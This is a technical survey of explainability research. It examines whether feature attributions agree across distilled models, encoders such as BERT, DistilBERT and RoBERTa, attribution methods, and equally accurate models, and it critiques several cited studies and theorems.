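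Ding and Koehn (2021) provide a little evidence on depth in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with different widths and numbers of layers and attention heads, and found noisy trends in explanation quality that depended heavily on the attribution method. They measured quality within each model rather than agreement between models, but their result gives little reason to expect a simple rule, such as models closer in depth having more similar explanations.

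### Why matching outputs allows different attributions

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's output probabilities. A student that does this perfectly on the training data can still have different explanations from its teacher. Suppose that "superb" and "moving" always occur together in the training reviews. A teacher that responds only to "superb" and a student that responds only to "moving" give the same probabilities for all of those reviews. The distillation loss is zero, but SHAP attributes the teacher's predictions entirely to "superb" and the student's entirely to "moving".

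Attribution scores depend on how a model behaves on altered inputs, such as a review with one word missing or a point between the text and a neutral baseline. The distillation loss covers only the texts in the training set. Integrated Gradients makes the gap easy to see. If teacher $T$ and student $S$ have the same output for text $x$ and for baseline $x'$, then

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{T}(x) = T(x)-T(x') = S(x)-S(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^{S}(x)$$

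The totals must match, but under the equation each model can divide its total among the words in any way. A two-class sentiment classifier gives only one independent probability per review, which is not enough to determine the scores of 200 words.

In practice, students don't match their teachers' outputs perfectly. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) distilled a 34-layer image classifier into an 18-layer one. The student was almost as accurate as the teacher on ImageNet (71.8% compared with 73.3%), but predicted the same class for only 81.2% of images. An 18-layer model trained without the teacher matched it on 76.8%, so distillation raised agreement by only 4.4 points.

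### Measured changes from teacher to student

The most relevant measurements for text come from Ding and Koehn. They distilled a 16-layer transformer that predicts the next word into a 4-layer one, following the procedure for DistilBERT. They then froze both networks and trained a new final layer on each to predict a grammatical property, for example whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Across four datasets, the Pearson correlation between the word scores of teacher and student was:

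| Attribution method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.10 to 0.29 |

All three methods multiplied the resulting gradients by the word's embedding. The amount of compression doesn't explain how much agreement was lost. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, only went from three layers to two, but its SmoothGrad correlations were low, at 0.07 to 0.45.

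Ding and Koehn treat a low correlation as a fault of the attribution method, because they expect a student trained to imitate its teacher to make decisions in a similar way. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) repeats this interpretation. The interpretation is circular when the question is whether the student has inherited the teacher's reasoning, because it assumes that the student has. A low correlation could just as well mean that the student reaches its predictions differently.

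The high values for SmoothGrad are also ambiguous. The method barely distinguished trained from untrained classifiers in Zafar and colleagues' tests, so it could make almost any student and teacher look alike. Ding and Koehn don't report how well two separately trained teachers agree, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from distillation.

Results for image models are similar. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) distilled the network VGG16 into students with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many channels per layer. They compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image support a class, using only images that the models classified correctly. The cosine similarity between teacher and student heatmaps fell from 0.71 for the largest student to 0.65 for the middle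 one and 0.56 for the smallest.

These numbers probably overstate the effect of distillation itself, because the teacher had learned from ImageNet before training on the task, while the students started from random weights and were 8 to 15 points worse on the task. However, Grad-CAM maps contain no negative values, so even unrelated maps have some positive similarity, and 0.56 indicates less agreement than it seems to. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021), in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, also found that SHAP explanations of the same image differed between teacher and student after ordinary distillation.

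Students do seem to inherit some of their teacher's attribution patterns. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which students' Grad-CAM maps were closer to the teacher's than an independently trained network's maps were. This is the right comparison because it separates the teacher's influence from what any network would learn from the same data.

Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, conclude that distillation passes on a teacher's broad focus better than the fine detail. They distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one with five combinations of settings. The distilled student's coarse heatmaps placed up to 6% more of their weight on the object than the undistilled student's did. Its fine-grained maps always placed less on the object, about 8% less in the best case. But Czufarow and Babin scored the maps against outlines of the objects instead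 of the teacher's maps. A student that copied its teacher's reliance on the background would therefore score badly even though it had inherited the teacher's explanations.

Their comparison of different teachers is more informative, because the 34-layer student scored nearly the same whether its teacher was a deep convolutional network, another convolutional design or a transformer. This suggests that the student's design influenced its explanations more than the choice of teacher did, although maps that score similarly against an outline can still differ from each other.

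### Training a student to match attributions

A developer who wants the student to keep the teacher's explanations can add them to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + \beta\,\lVert \tilde a_T - \tilde a_S\rVert_2$$

Here $\tilde a_T$ and $\tilde a_S$ are the teacher's and student's attributions, scaled to length 1, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the attribution term. Because both have length 1, the squared distance between them equals $2 - 2\cos(a_T,a_S)$, so reducing it raises the cosine similarity.

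With a term of this kind, Park and colleagues raised the similarity for their three students from 0.71, 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.87, 0.84 and 0.81. Both the term and the similarity measure used Grad-CAM, but results from another attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, suggest that the students had not simply learned to do well on the measure. Under that method, the most important point fell on the object in 65% of images for the teacher, 53% for the smallest ordinary student, and 64% for the smallest student trained with a variant of the matching term.

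Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that training a student to match the teacher's explanations also helps it imitate the teacher's predictions, especially when data are scarce. With 50 images per class, agreement with the teacher rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. With the full dataset, it rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%. This is plausibly because many different students could match the teacher's outputs on a small dataset, and matching the explanations as well rules some of them out.

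Alharbi and colleagues instead trained a separate network to approximate the teacher's SHAP values and fed its output into the student. Even with this input, the student's predictions may depend on different parts of the image than the teacher's do.

In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the full BERT model on each task and distilled it into Turc's six-layer BERT with a matching term based on Integrated Gradients. The student averaged 83.4 on eight language tasks, compared with 81.6 for ordinary distillation and 84.1 for the teacher. On SST-2, which has short sentences, the gain over ordinary distillation was less than one point. Wu and colleagues suggest that when texts are short, a student can already pick up the teacher's attributions from its output probabilities.

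Two details limit what this result shows about explanations. To save computation, the training method used a single step along the path from baseline to text. The formula places that step at the text itself, so it reduces to the ordinary gradient there multiplied by the difference between the text and the baseline. The student therefore learned to match something close to Gradient × Input, and full Integrated Gradients scores could still differ. The main results also cover only task performance, so the gain doesn't show how closely the student's word rankings follow the teacher's.

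### What DistilBERT inherits

In most of these experiments the teacher had already learned the task. DistilBERT, however, was distilled before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning it and BERT on IMDB produces two separate classifiers, and nothing pushes DistilBERT towards the words that the fine-tuned BERT relies on. Wu and colleagues note that they have not tested this kind of distillation, which happens before training on any particular task.

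On this basis, DistilBERT's explanations should match BERT's less closely than the explanations of Park and colleagues' student models matched their teacher's, and even those drifted from the teacher's. But two other differences should help DistilBERT match BERT. It started from BERT's layers, while those students started from random weights, and BERT's probabilities for 30,000 tokens are a much richer signal than the output of a two-label classifier.

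Pruning experiments suggest that keeping some of the teacher's weights may help. When Park and colleagues removed 97% of VGG16's weights in stages and retrained the rest, the pruned network's similarity to the original was 0.79, higher than that of any student distilled in the ordinary way. The pruned network was also more accurate than those students, which may explain part of the difference.

Of these experiments, Ding and Koehn's is closest to DistilBERT's situation, because their student learned from the teacher's general word predictions and only afterwards received a new layer for the task. With Integrated Gradients, the correlations between student and teacher were 0.22 to 0.45, which suggests that DistilBERT's rankings may differ considerably from BERT's. These figures are only a rough guide, because Ding and Koehn's models predict the next word instead of a hidden one, and ordinary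 fine-tuning would change the layers that Ding and Koehn froze.

A study could test the effect of distillation directly by fine-tuning BERT, DistilBERT and the six-layer BERT on the same reviews, with several seeds each. If DistilBERT's rankings were closer to BERT's than the six-layer BERT's were, after allowing for each model's retraining baseline, distillation would be the likely reason. SHAP would be a more demanding choice than gradient saliency, which depends less on the classifier.

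## The same model explained by different methods

Suppose one team explains DistilBERT with Grad-SHAP and another explains RoBERTa with Deep-SHAP. Both publish "SHAP values" for the same film reviews, and their word rankings barely correlate. The rankings could have been just as far apart if both teams had explained the same DistilBERT model, so readers can't conclude from the low correlation alone that the encoders rely on different words.

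The evidence for this comes from *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, in which Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, with three seeds each. Two of their datasets, IMDB and SST-2, contain film reviews. The other three contain pairs of texts. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates.

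They compared attention weights with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on 500 test examples per model. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation on the text with its activation on a baseline and passes the differences back to the input. The SHAP approximations are Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The table shows the average Kendall's τ over all tokens for some pairs of methods.

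| Methods | Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MNLI | SNLI | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| | BiLSTM | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| | BiLSTM | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | DistilBERT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
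| | BiLSTM | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | DistilBERT | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| | BiLSTM | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Agreement is lower for DistilBERT than for the BiLSTM in every case. On SST-2, the two versions of SHAP put about 90% of token pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM, but only 52% for DistilBERT, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

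DeepLIFT may be part of the reason. Sarpong and Commey note that it matches Integrated Gradients only under conditions that exclude skip connections, which DistilBERT has throughout. The BiLSTM doesn't strictly meet these conditions either, because its gates multiply signals together, but the two methods still agreed well on its film-review predictions.

### Agreement as a test of a method

Neely and colleagues were responding to the common practice of judging explanations by their agreement with established attribution methods. Jain and Wallace had argued in 2019 that attention weights are not explanations, partly because they correlated weakly with those methods. On DistilBERT, however, the established methods also correlate weakly with one another. Attention had correlations of 0.05 to 0.27 with the other methods, while LIME and DeepLIFT had correlations of 0.00 to 0.15. Rejecting attention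 for low agreement would therefore mean rejecting the established methods too.

They also doubt that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which should rank higher, and several rankings may be equally faithful. They therefore recommend trying several methods and asking people whether the results fit their intuition. That advice is weaker than the criticism because, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, human judgement can measure only how plausible an explanation is.

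None of this rules out using rank agreement to compare encoders. That comparison tests whether two rankings are similar, so neither has to be the standard for the other.

### Methods that compute different things

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers later showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

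Krishna and colleagues also compared six methods on a recurrent network that sorts news by topic, using each method's top 11 words in texts that averaged 44 words. Gradient saliency and Gradient × Input shared 61% of their top words, compared with 25% expected by chance. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because they ran LIME and KernelSHAP either until the scores settled or with far more samples than usual.

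Sarpong and Commey offer a different explanation, which is that much of the reported disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. One of their examples is the function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Adding a second feature shows how this can reverse a ranking:

$$f(x,y) = 1 - e^{-5x} + 0.2\,y$$

At $x = y = 1$, the gradient is 0.034 for $x$ and 0.2 for $y$, so gradient saliency ranks $y$ first. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero gives 0.993 to $x$ and 0.2 to $y$, so it ranks $x$ first. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at this input, while Integrated Gradients divides the total change in output from the baseline between $x$ and $y$.

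Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this account. Gradient saliency agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also measures contributions. Methods from different pairs agreed poorly.

The model affects how much the choice of baseline, path, perturbations and definition of an absent feature matters. For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ with a baseline of zero, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values all give feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$. They can diverge only when the model is nonlinear. Sarpong and Commey therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices, and otherwise reflects the choices. The gap between the BiLSTM and DistilBERT may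 be partly a real difference between the models in how strongly the effect of one word depends on the others.

### Checks before comparing rankings

Sarpong and Commey propose a series of checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree. Both methods must first explain the same output. A two-class sentiment model has a probability $p$ for the positive label and a corresponding log-odds $z$, and a study could explain either. For gradient saliency the choice doesn't affect the ranking, because

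$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i}$$

and the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every token. With Integrated Gradients the factor changes along the path from the baseline to the text, so the two outputs can produce different rankings.

To be compared, the methods must also score the same units. On images, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP when both scored large patches, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The two pairs differ in method as well as unit, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the units, but it shows that a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing them.

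The next check is whether the methods use the same baseline and the same value function, which defines the model's output when some words are absent. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which switching from a zero baseline to an average input reversed the sign of most Integrated Gradients scores. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, LIME masked tokens while Integrated Gradients used a padding token as its baseline, so the comparison that produced their low correlations fails this check.

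The last check is to estimate approximation error by comparing each method's scores with those it gives when run with many more steps or samples. With a single baseline, Grad-SHAP is essentially Integrated Gradients with randomly chosen steps, so the two methods estimate the same quantity. Their correlation of about 0.5 on DistilBERT therefore probably reflects poor approximation by one or both. Neely and colleagues don't report this error.

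### Sampling noise in KernelSHAP

Approximation error can also make two encoders look more different than they are. Suppose the exact SHAP values of two models for the same text have correlation $r_0$ and variance $V$ across words. KernelSHAP adds a random error to each value. On three tabular datasets, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the variance of this error falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of sampled subsets. If the error variance is $c/n$ and the two models' errors are independent, the measured correlation is

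$$r = \frac{r_0}{1 + \dfrac{c}{nV}}$$

For example, let $r_0 = 0.8$ and suppose the error variance equals $V$ at 500 samples. The measured correlation is then 0.40 with 500 samples, 0.64 with 2,000 and 0.75 with 8,000. The ratio $c/V$ may also differ between encoders. If it is larger for RoBERTa, pairs that include RoBERTa will show lower agreement at the same budget, even if the exact values agree equally well for every pair.

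Long texts are especially vulnerable to instability. According to *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), KernelSHAP starts with the smallest and largest subsets, includes every subset of those sizes if its budget allows, then fills the rest of the budget with random subsets. For a 20-token sentence, the budget of $2L + 2{,}048$ subsets that Zafar and colleagues used covers every subset with one or two tokens present or missing. A 200-token review has 400 subsets with one token present or missing, but 39,800 with two, so almost all the remaining budget is filled by random sampling. *Shaping Up SHAP* identifies this random step as the likely main cause of instability. In its example, three identical runs on one record selected different sets of four features.

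Studies disagree about whether this noise is large compared with the effect of retraining. Caraker and colleagues counted the feature pairs whose order was unstable in a tabular dataset. KernelSHAP draws values for absent features from a set of background records. When they repeated KernelSHAP on one network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background records and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable.

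Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found a similar pattern on small tabular datasets. On large ones, however, repeating SHAP generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did. On a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of SHAP runs on the same trained transformer.

That model had only ten features, so 1,024 subsets cover every combination of them. The variation therefore probably came from the choice of 100 background records. A text study that replaces absent words with a fixed placeholder avoids this source of noise, but it still has to sample subsets of words.

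### Stability as a property of a model and a method

More samples reduce noise, but the choice of method can still change which model appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that researchers need to name the attribution method when they make claims about stability, just as they need to name the test when they claim statistical significance.

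They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For the first ten passes through the data, only the new output layer could change, and after that the whole network could. They compared heatmaps from passes 8 and 19 and measured the Jaccard overlap of the highlighted regions, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Two related heatmap methods gave these averages:

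| | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is the least stable under both methods, so only part of the ranking depends on the method. The networks differ in stability even though all three ended up almost equally good at the task.

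The reversal is also less general than it looks from the averages, because the leading network changes in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. InceptionV3 leads under both methods for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 leads under both for healthy lungs and COVID-19. The averages give tuberculosis 53% of the weight, although it accounts for 4% of the test images. Without this weighting, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible. They report no repeated training runs, so some of the differences between networks may come from the random seed.

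The strongest objection they consider is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement is expected and can be useful. They partly accept this and reply that it strengthens their case, because a result from one method then can't support a general claim about stability. That reply supports the narrow claim that researchers should name the method, but not their further advice to prefer networks whose stability scores are similar under different methods. If the methods measure different things, similar scores are not obviously desirable, and results from two heatmap methods in the same family are weak evidence that DenseNet201 is robust.

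The retraining results for text also depend on the method. In Zafar and colleagues' experiments, the order of BERT and RoBERTa changed with the method on every dataset except IMDB. DistilBERT ranked first in every case, so its lead is much better evidence of a difference between encoders than the order of the other two.

### Overlap between methods and prediction confidence

Agreement between methods may also vary from text to text. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) studied DeBERTa-v3, a newer encoder in the same broad family as BERT, in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*. They used it to classify medical abstracts without training it on the task, by checking which disease-category description each abstract supports. They explained its predictions with SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out with a mask token, Gradient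 × Input, and attention multiplied by its gradient.

The average Jaccard overlap between the methods' top 20 tokens was 0.27. Overlap was highest between SHAP and LIME (0.31) and lowest between SHAP and the attention method (0.19). The table compares the average overlap in each category with recall, the share of that category's abstracts that the model classified correctly.

| Category | Recall | Overlap between methods |
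|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 85.7% | 0.33 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.28 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.30 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.24 |
| General conditions | 6.0% | 0.17 |

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods agree more when the model is more confident. The evidence is thin, because each overlap figure comes from a single abstract. Recall is also a poor substitute for the model's confidence in a particular prediction. The model classified the "general" abstract correctly and may have been quite sure of it, despite failing on most others in that category. Among the other four abstracts, overlap doesn't follow the order of recall.

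Hwang and colleagues used the predicted probabilities themselves, but to study how explanations vary across repeated SHAP runs rather than across methods. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but those for confident predictions sometimes varied about as much as the randomised rankings used as a reference. On the large credit dataset, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. Jukić and colleagues had likewise found less agreement between methods on easy-to-learn examples. High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a stable ranking, so a study that keeps only confident predictions still needs to measure the noise.

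### Testing encoders with more than one method

A study of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa should use at least two methods that compute different quantities, such as Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP. Comparing gradient saliency with SmoothGrad would be a weaker test, because those two often agree anyway. *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that each method has its own bias toward certain words and positions, so the study needs a separate retraining baseline for each.

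The study should then report whether the encoder pairs rank in the same order of agreement under both methods. If BERT and DistilBERT agree most and BERT and RoBERTa least under both, after allowing for the baselines, the encoders are a likelier cause of the order than the method. A matching order alone is modest evidence, because three pairs have only six possible orders, so two unrelated methods would match one time in six. The gaps between pairs should also be larger than the variation between training runs. If the order changes, the study should report each result as a finding about those encoders under that method, because averaging the two methods would hide the change.

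## Why models with the same predictions can have different explanations

Distillation can leave a teacher relying on "superb" and its student on "moving" if every training review contains both words or neither. The same ambiguity affects models trained separately on such reviews. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "superb" is present and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ do the same for "moving". Consider three models:

$$f_1 = x_1,\qquad f_2 = x_2,\qquad f_3 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$$

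| Words in the review | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Only "superb" | 1 | 0 | ½ | no |
| Only "moving" | 0 | 1 | ½ | no |

The models have identical outputs on all the data. With a baseline of zero, their attributions for a review containing both words are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The attribution method does not cause this disagreement, because the models are linear. Each explanation is correct for its own model, but an analyst who trained only $f_1$ would be wrong to conclude that "moving" has nothing to do with film sentiment.

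More reviews of the same kind wouldn't help, because any model of the form $wx_1 + (1-w)x_2$ fits them perfectly. With $w = 2$, the attributions are (2, −1), so "moving" appears to count against a positive label. One review containing only "superb" would be enough to fix $w$. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding that trained models with nearly equal accuracy had attributions of opposite sign for the same feature.

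Without such a review, the training procedure determines which function the model learns. A penalty on squared weights leads to $f_3$, because $w^2 + (1-w)^2$ is smallest at $w = ½$. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1, so it does not determine $w$. A decision tree needs only one split to fit the data, so it will use one word and ignore the other.

### The Rashomon set

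In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film about conflicting accounts of one event. For a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{H} : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $f^*$ is the best model in the class. Since nobody can measure the loss on all possible data, *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) also gives a practical version that uses validation data and requires all the models to share one training set.

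Whether BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa belong to one such set depends on the tolerance. On IMDB, RoBERTa was two to three percentage points more accurate than the others, so the set contains only RoBERTa at a tolerance of one point and all three models at a tolerance of three. On the biographies, the models were equally accurate, so the set contains all three at any tolerance.

Membership limits only a model's loss, so two members can make different predictions. Two sentiment classifiers that are both 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of reviews if they make their mistakes on different ones. Matching predictions, as in the example above, is a stricter condition, but models that meet it can still have different explanations.

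### Trees and linear models on tabular data

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, published in March 2026, measures how often models that make the same predictions have different explanations. On each of 24 datasets, with 4 to 856 features, the author trained four kinds of tree model (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests) and a logistic regression, then kept the test examples that all five labeled the same way. The author compared the SHAP rankings for each of the ten pairs of models, making 93,510 comparisons in total.

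The Spearman correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one, although a swap between third and fourth place is enough to cause this. In 8.0%, the two models had no top-three feature in common.

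On a dataset for predicting income, XGBoost mostly ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while education, sex and age ranked higher for logistic regression. The relationship field records whether someone is a husband or a wife, which also reveals their sex. Some of this disagreement could therefore come from each model using a different one of two overlapping features, as with "superb" and "moving".

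The paper defines two models as equivalent if they give the same label to every example in a dataset, but the five models agreed on only 68% of test examples on average. The experiment uses a weaker standard, matching labels one example at a time and ignoring differences in confidence.

The explanation method also differed between the model classes. The author used TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm, for the trees and KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for the logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, but the two algorithms can also treat absent features differently. As a check, the author used LIME for every model on five datasets. Agreement between trees was 0.658, close to the main result, while agreement between trees and the linear model was 0.580, well above the main result of 0.415. The gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The author attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, which makes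 all models look more alike. That is plausible, but a mismatch between the SHAP algorithms would have produced the same pattern.

For a comparison of BERT with RoBERTa, the most relevant result is a smaller experiment that included neural networks:

| Pair | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 |
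| Neural and tree | 0.509 |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 |

Neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with trees or linear models. The author admits that this doesn't fit the paper's account neatly and suggests that random initialisation may be the cause.

### Testing the theorem

The paper also offers a theorem according to which the gap between classes is unavoidable whenever the true relationship contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. The proof has four steps:

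1. In a linear model, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, which doesn't depend on any other feature.
2. A tree model can learn the interaction, so its SHAP value for one feature also depends on the other.
3. As the dataset grows, two tree models with the same predictions converge to the same function. Their SHAP values therefore converge too, and their rank correlation approaches 1.
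4. The interaction keeps the correlation between a tree and a linear model below 1 by some fixed amount, so a gap remains however much data there is.

Step 3 fails in the two-word example. One tree splits on "superb" and the other on "moving", and they agree on every review, however many reviews there are. Computing SHAP values requires the average output when "superb" is present and "moving" takes a random value. If half the reviews contain both words, this average is 1 for the first tree and ½ for the second. The averages differ because half of each comes from a review with "superb" but without "moving", which never occurs in the data. The proof wrongly assumes that such averages converge whenever the models almost never disagree on real data. The two trees rank the words in opposite orders, so the correlation between their rankings is −1. If the random seed decides which word a tree uses,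 the average correlation between trees is 0 instead of 1.

Two models with the same predictions on the data would have the same SHAP values if every combination of features occurred in the data. When features are correlated, some combinations are rare or missing, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes as an out-of-distribution problem. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends averaging over such inputs, because a model's inputs cause its output and we can set them to any value. On that view, the two trees are different programs with different explanations. Conditional Shapley values, which use only combinations that occur, would give both trees the same scores.

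There are also smaller problems. Step 3 treats Spearman correlation as continuous, but scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are almost equal and have a correlation of −1. Step 4 counts sign changes in a feature's SHAP value, but these need not change the feature's rank. The theorem also wrongly implies that the gap disappears when there are no interactions. For example, if the risk of an illness rises with age and, independently of age, is high at both low and high body temperatures, a tree can give temperature a large score where a linear model gives it almost none.

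None of this affects the measurements, but it means we can't use the theorem to predict that models of the same class will agree, on text or any other data.

### The within-class correlation of 1.000

The paper's central experiment appears to support step 3. On 20 datasets with fixed training and test splits, the correlation between XGBoost models with different seeds was 1.000 ± 0.000, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369. The paper concludes that training variance explains none of the gap.

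The figure of 1.000 probably compares identical copies of a model, with no training variance to measure. XGBoost uses its seed mainly to choose random subsets of rows and columns, but the study used the default settings, which keep all rows and columns. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models without subsampling and got identical rankings every time. Logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single optimum, so retraining it produces the same model.

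The correlation of 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM is a better guide to agreement within the class. With that figure, the gap between classes is roughly 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 0.63. Trees that do vary with the seed can still agree closely by other measures. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained boosted trees with subsampling and found an average cosine similarity of 0.984 between their SHAP explanations, each averaged over 200 patients.

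### An impossibility result for correlated features

In May 2026 Caraker and colleagues published a theorem about three properties that one might want from a feature ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model.
- It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

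They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally acceptable models rank some pair of features in opposite orders. For $f_1$ and $f_2$, a complete ranking has to put either "superb" or "moving" first. If it puts "superb" first, stability requires the same order for $f_2$, but a ranking faithful to $f_2$ puts "moving" first. Putting "moving" first leads to the same contradiction with $f_1$.

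The proof is correct, and the proof checker Lean has verified it, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues support this assumption with a symmetry argument. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then for any model that scores them differently, there is an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. Swapping the features turns $f_1$ into $f_2$ but leaves $f_3$ unchanged, so a training procedure that always returns $f_3$ avoids the problem by producing a tie. Caraker and colleagues accept deterministic training as an exception.

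Some classes of model divide credit between correlated features more unevenly than others. A linear model with a penalty on absolute weights tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. In boosting, the feature that the first tree picks accounts for much of the shared signal, while random forests train their trees separately and spread the credit more evenly. Model classes can therefore disagree even without interactions, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. For boosted trees and a correlation of 0.95, the paper's formula $1/(1-\rho^2)$ implies that the favoured feature gets about ten times the credit of the other, but the ratio in simulations was between 1.3 and 2.6.

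To test the theory on real data, Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on 30 measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast tumours. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value. The largest perimeter and the largest area have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of cases, close to the maximum of 50%. Average area and average number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped in just 2% of cases. A loan dataset had no unstable pairs, although the borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, because age was about three times as important. For their order to be unstable, two features must therefore be about equally important as well as correlated.

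The 48% comes from models that each had a different split of the data, which adds variation. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% flipped more than a tenth of the time when the split varied, compared with 23% when it was fixed. The main finding still holds with a fixed split, since the most unstable pair flipped about half the time there too.

Averaging scores over more models reduced the flip rate only slowly. For perimeter and area, the rate was 45% with averages over ten models and 30% with averages over 25. The paper reports zero for averages over 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was presumably just one such average and no other to compare it with.

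### The same model class with different settings

Explanations can also change when the model class and seed stay the same. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 strengths of the L2 penalty on each of 100 data splits. Each combination of penalty strength and split has a single optimum, so any difference between explanations within a split comes from the penalty.

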